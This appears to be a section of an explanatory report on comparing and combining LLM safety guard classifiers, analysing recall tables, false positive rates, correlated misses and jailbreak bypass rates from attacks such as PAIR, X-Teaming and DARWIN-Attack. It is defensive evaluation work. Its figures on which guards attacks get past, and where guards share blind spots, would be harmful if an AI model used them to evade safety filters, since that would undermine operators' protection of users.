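### Duplicate columns and decisive columns

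A plain mean of a table with nine columns gives each column a weight of one ninth, so whoever chose the datasets also set the weights.

Suppose someone added two datasets to *DARWIN*'s table, and every guard scored the same on them as on HarmBench. The HarmBench scores would then fill three of the 11 columns and carry 27% of the weight in the mean. Qwen3Guard's mean would rise to 87.2 and YuFeng-XGuard's would fall to 86.5, reversing their order, even though the new columns add no information about either guard.

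The real table partly has this problem, because three of its nine columns are lists of mostly plain requests. One remedy is to average those three first, then take the mean of the resulting seven numbers. This lowers Llama Guard 3's mean from 69.5 to 61.5. Qwen3Guard stays in second place, but its lead over Nemotron Guard shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.4.

Duplicate columns don't change a guard's worst score, but a single cell can decide it. Four of the six guards have their lowest recall on S-Eval, the benchmark that shares authors with YuFeng-XGuard. Without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard's lowest recall is 74.8%, which moves it from fourth to second, less than a point behind YuFeng-XGuard. Sampling error also matters more here. If S-Eval supplied 250 prompts, as seems likely from the scores, Granite Guardian's lead over Qwen3Guard in that column is ten prompts. Adding columns can lower a guard's minimum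 but never raise it, so comparing worst scores from tables with different attacks is unfair.

Comparing guards by their worst column is of little use when one attack beats every guard. In Wang and colleagues' results on Llama 3, X-Teaming got past WildGuard 98% of the time and the original Llama Guard 100% of the time. The two guards are nearly tied on this measure, but the mean bypass rate is 35% for WildGuard and 70% for Llama Guard. A reader could treat X-Teaming as a problem that neither guard solves and compare them on the other eight attacks, where the highest bypass rate is 80% for WildGuard and 97% for Llama Guard.

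Even the lowest recall in a guard's row can greatly overstate how well the guard will do against an attacker who adapts. YuFeng-XGuard caught at least 75.5% of the prompts in every column of the recall table, but DARWIN-Attack got 99.2% of HarmBench's requests past it.

### Blocking when either guard objects

YuFeng-XGuard is weakest on HarmBench, where Qwen3Guard is strong, and Qwen3Guard is weakest on S-Eval, where YuFeng-XGuard is strong. An operator could run both and block a prompt if either one flags it. *DARWIN* didn't test any pairs, but its table does put limits on what a pair could do. If the two guards have recall r₁ and r₂ in a column, then

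the higher of r₁ and r₂ ≤ joint recall ≤ the smaller of 100% and r₁ + r₂.

The pair catches everything the better guard catches, which gives the lower limit. The pair reaches the upper limit if the two guards never catch the same prompt or never miss the same prompt.

| Column | Qwen3Guard | YuFeng-XGuard | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.2% | 75.5% | 98.2–100% |
| S-Eval | 52.0% | 92.0% | 92.0–100% |
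| Semantic Router | 74.8% | 80.8% | 80.8–100% |
| JailbreakHub | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.8–100% |

The lower limit is above 80.8% in the five columns left out here, so the pair scores at least 80.8% in its worst column, compared with 75.5% for YuFeng-XGuard alone. The pair's mean is at least 91.5%.

Llama Guard 3 would be nearly as good a partner for YuFeng-XGuard by this test. That pair would also score at least 80.8% in its worst column, and its mean would be at least 91.4%. Llama Guard 3's own mean is 15 points below Qwen3Guard's, but YuFeng-XGuard is weak mainly on HarmBench, where both partners score higher. A guard's average is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a pair.

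Two weak guards together may still catch fewer prompts than one stronger guard. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 catch 33.2% and 31.2% of JailbreakHub's prompts, so together they can catch at most 64.4%, which is less than the 77.2% Granite Guardian catches by itself.

These limits all apply to fixed prompts. An adaptive attacker would have to find a prompt that passes both guards, but DARWIN-Attack's near-perfect results against Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard came from searches against each guard separately. The pair can't be easier to beat than either guard alone, but those results don't show how much harder it would be.

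### The price in false positives

The same limits apply to harmless prompts. With false positive rates f₁ and f₂,

the higher of f₁ and f₂ ≤ joint FPR ≤ the smaller of 100% and f₁ + f₂.

YuFeng-XGuard flagged 6% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 41% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. Any pair that includes it will flag at least those shares. According to *DARWIN*, DARWIN-Guard had the lowest rate of any guard on JailbreakBench's harmless requests, at 20%, so Qwen3Guard's rate must be at least 20%. On these figures, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard together could flag 61% or more.

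Comparing a pair of guards with a single guard on recall alone is unfair because the pair may have a higher false positive rate (FPR). Two guards set to an FPR of 2% each have a joint FPR between 2% and 4%, and at 4% the operator gets twice as many false alarms as with one guard. Setting each guard to 1% guarantees a joint FPR of at most 2% on similar traffic, but both guards then lose some recall. It is better to run both on the same calibration prompts and adjust the two thresholds until their joint FPR is 2%. The pair is worth having only if it then catches more attacks than the better guard does alone at 2%. Otherwise, lowering one guard's threshold might achieve the same recall with half the computation.

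An operator who cares more about false positives can block a prompt only when both guards flag it. The joint false positive rate is then at most the lower of the two guards' rates, but recall falls. On S-Eval, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard agree on only 44% to 52% of the harmful prompts.

### Why guards miss the same prompts

Where a pair falls between its limits depends on how many prompts both guards miss. If JailbreakHub also supplied 250 prompts, Qwen3Guard missed 49 of them and YuFeng-XGuard missed 48. Those totals fit all of the following cases:

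| How the misses relate | Missed by both | Pair's recall |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 100% |
| Independent | about 9 | about 96% |
| As much overlap as possible | 48 | 80.8% |

The recall table would be identical in all three cases, because it contains only each guard's total. To tell the cases apart, you need both guards' verdicts on every prompt.

Shared training data is one reason to expect guards' errors to overlap. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2024), a benchmark of guardrails, attributes some defences' failures on new attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks used to develop those defences. Two guards trained on the same narrow range would have the same gaps and learn the same labelling mistakes.

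A shared base model can have a similar effect. DARWIN-Guard started as a copy of Qwen3Guard and has higher recall in all nine columns, so adding Qwen3Guard to it isn't guaranteed to raise recall. Qwen3Guard might still catch a few prompts that DARWIN-Guard no longer catches, but a prompt that Qwen3Guard couldn't interpret may well get past both guards.

Guards with nothing in common can also miss the same prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half the prompts in a column are easy and neither guard misses any of them. On the hard half, each guard misses 40%, independently of the other. Each guard's overall miss rate is 20%, so someone who assumed independence across the whole column would expect both guards to miss the same 4% of prompts. They actually both miss 8%, because all the misses fall in the hard half.

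### What happened when researchers combined defences

There are few measured results for combinations of guards. Wang and colleagues mention combinations of defences in their abstract, but they measured bypass rates, delay and false positives only for single guards. Chu and colleagues ran eight defences together, and the four attacks that remained most effective still had attack success rates (ASRs) of 17% to 34%.

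Their bypass rates can also show how much the misses overlapped. If the misses were independent, the combined bypass rate would be the product of the separate defences' rates. The third column below multiplies only the rates listed beside it, and including the other defences could only lower the product.

| Attack | Bypass rates of separate defences | Product | All defences together |
|---|---|---|---|
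| PAIR | Erase-and-Check 51%, Llama Guard 2 48%, Llama Guard 3 43% | 11% | 20% |
| COLD | Erase-and-Check 84%, Llama Guard 2 60%, Llama Guard 3 46% | 23% | 29% |
| Zulu | Perplexity filter 14%, Llama Guard 3 76% | 11% | 11% |

About twice as many PAIR prompts got past all the defences as would have if the defences had missed prompts independently. Llama Guard 2 and 3 come from the same developer and do the same job, so some overlap in what they miss is unsurprising. For Zulu, where a perplexity filter and a harm classifier caught most of the prompts, the result is close to independence. Those two defences react to quite different properties of a prompt. This is only one attack, though, and the filter caught so many prompts that the share getting past all the defences couldn't have exceeded 14%.

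The test requests appear to include some that no reasonable policy would forbid. Every guard would be right to pass these, which may explain some of PAIR's overlap. The success rates fit this explanation. Without any defence, 61% of PAIR's prompts succeeded, compared with about 85% of those that got past every defence. Mild requests would produce this pattern, since the target model would also be willing to answer them. The figures are also averages over eight target models. If the prompts made for some models were harder to detect than those made for others, the averages would show overlap even if the misses were independent for each model.

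A guard can also block prompts that the target model would have refused itself. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the original Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attack prompts sent to Llama 3, averaged over the nine attacks, but the average ASR fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%. If the guard had blocked successful and unsuccessful prompts at the same rate, the average would have been just under 20% (each attack's ASR without a guard multiplied by its bypass rate). Llama 3 would probably have refused much of what the guard blocked, although three of the attacks could adapt to the guard, which may also explain some of the difference.

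Chu and colleagues' table doesn't include delay or false positives for the combination, so it doesn't show whether running all eight guards is practical. An operator can estimate the delay from single-guard figures. If two guards run one after the other, a harmless prompt has to pass through both, so two guards that each take half a second add one second. Running them at the same time reduces the delay to that of the slower guard, but both have to stay in memory, which means 16 billion parameters for Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard.

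### What to ask of a published table

Before choosing a guard from someone else's table, a user should be able to answer these questions:

- What does a cell measure? A reader needs to know whether it is recall, a bypass rate or an ASR, how many tries each request got, and whether the attack adapted to the guard. For an ASR, the target model and the judge matter too.
- How many harmless prompts did each guard flag, and did those prompts resemble the user's own traffic?
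- How did the researchers run each guard? *DARWIN* used YuFeng-XGuard's first decision without its written explanation, and ran Granite Guardian without its thinking mode. It also counted unreadable verdicts as errors. An operator who blocks whenever a verdict is unreadable would get higher recall and more false positives from the same model.
- Do the columns include the attacks that matter for this service? *DARWIN*'s recall table tests the classification of prompts, so it is little help to someone worried about long conversations.
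- Who built the guard, the attacks and the datasets? A guard's own developers may have tuned it on similar prompts, while running its rivals on default settings.
- How large are the samples, and how much do repeated runs differ? A lead of two points may be only a few prompts.
- Are the verdicts on each prompt public? They are essential for choosing a pair.

If the verdicts aren't public, a user can often produce them. All six guards in the ranking above have public weights, so a user can run two of them on a few hundred harmful prompts and a larger set of harmless ones, then count the harmful prompts that both miss and the harmless prompts that at least one flags.
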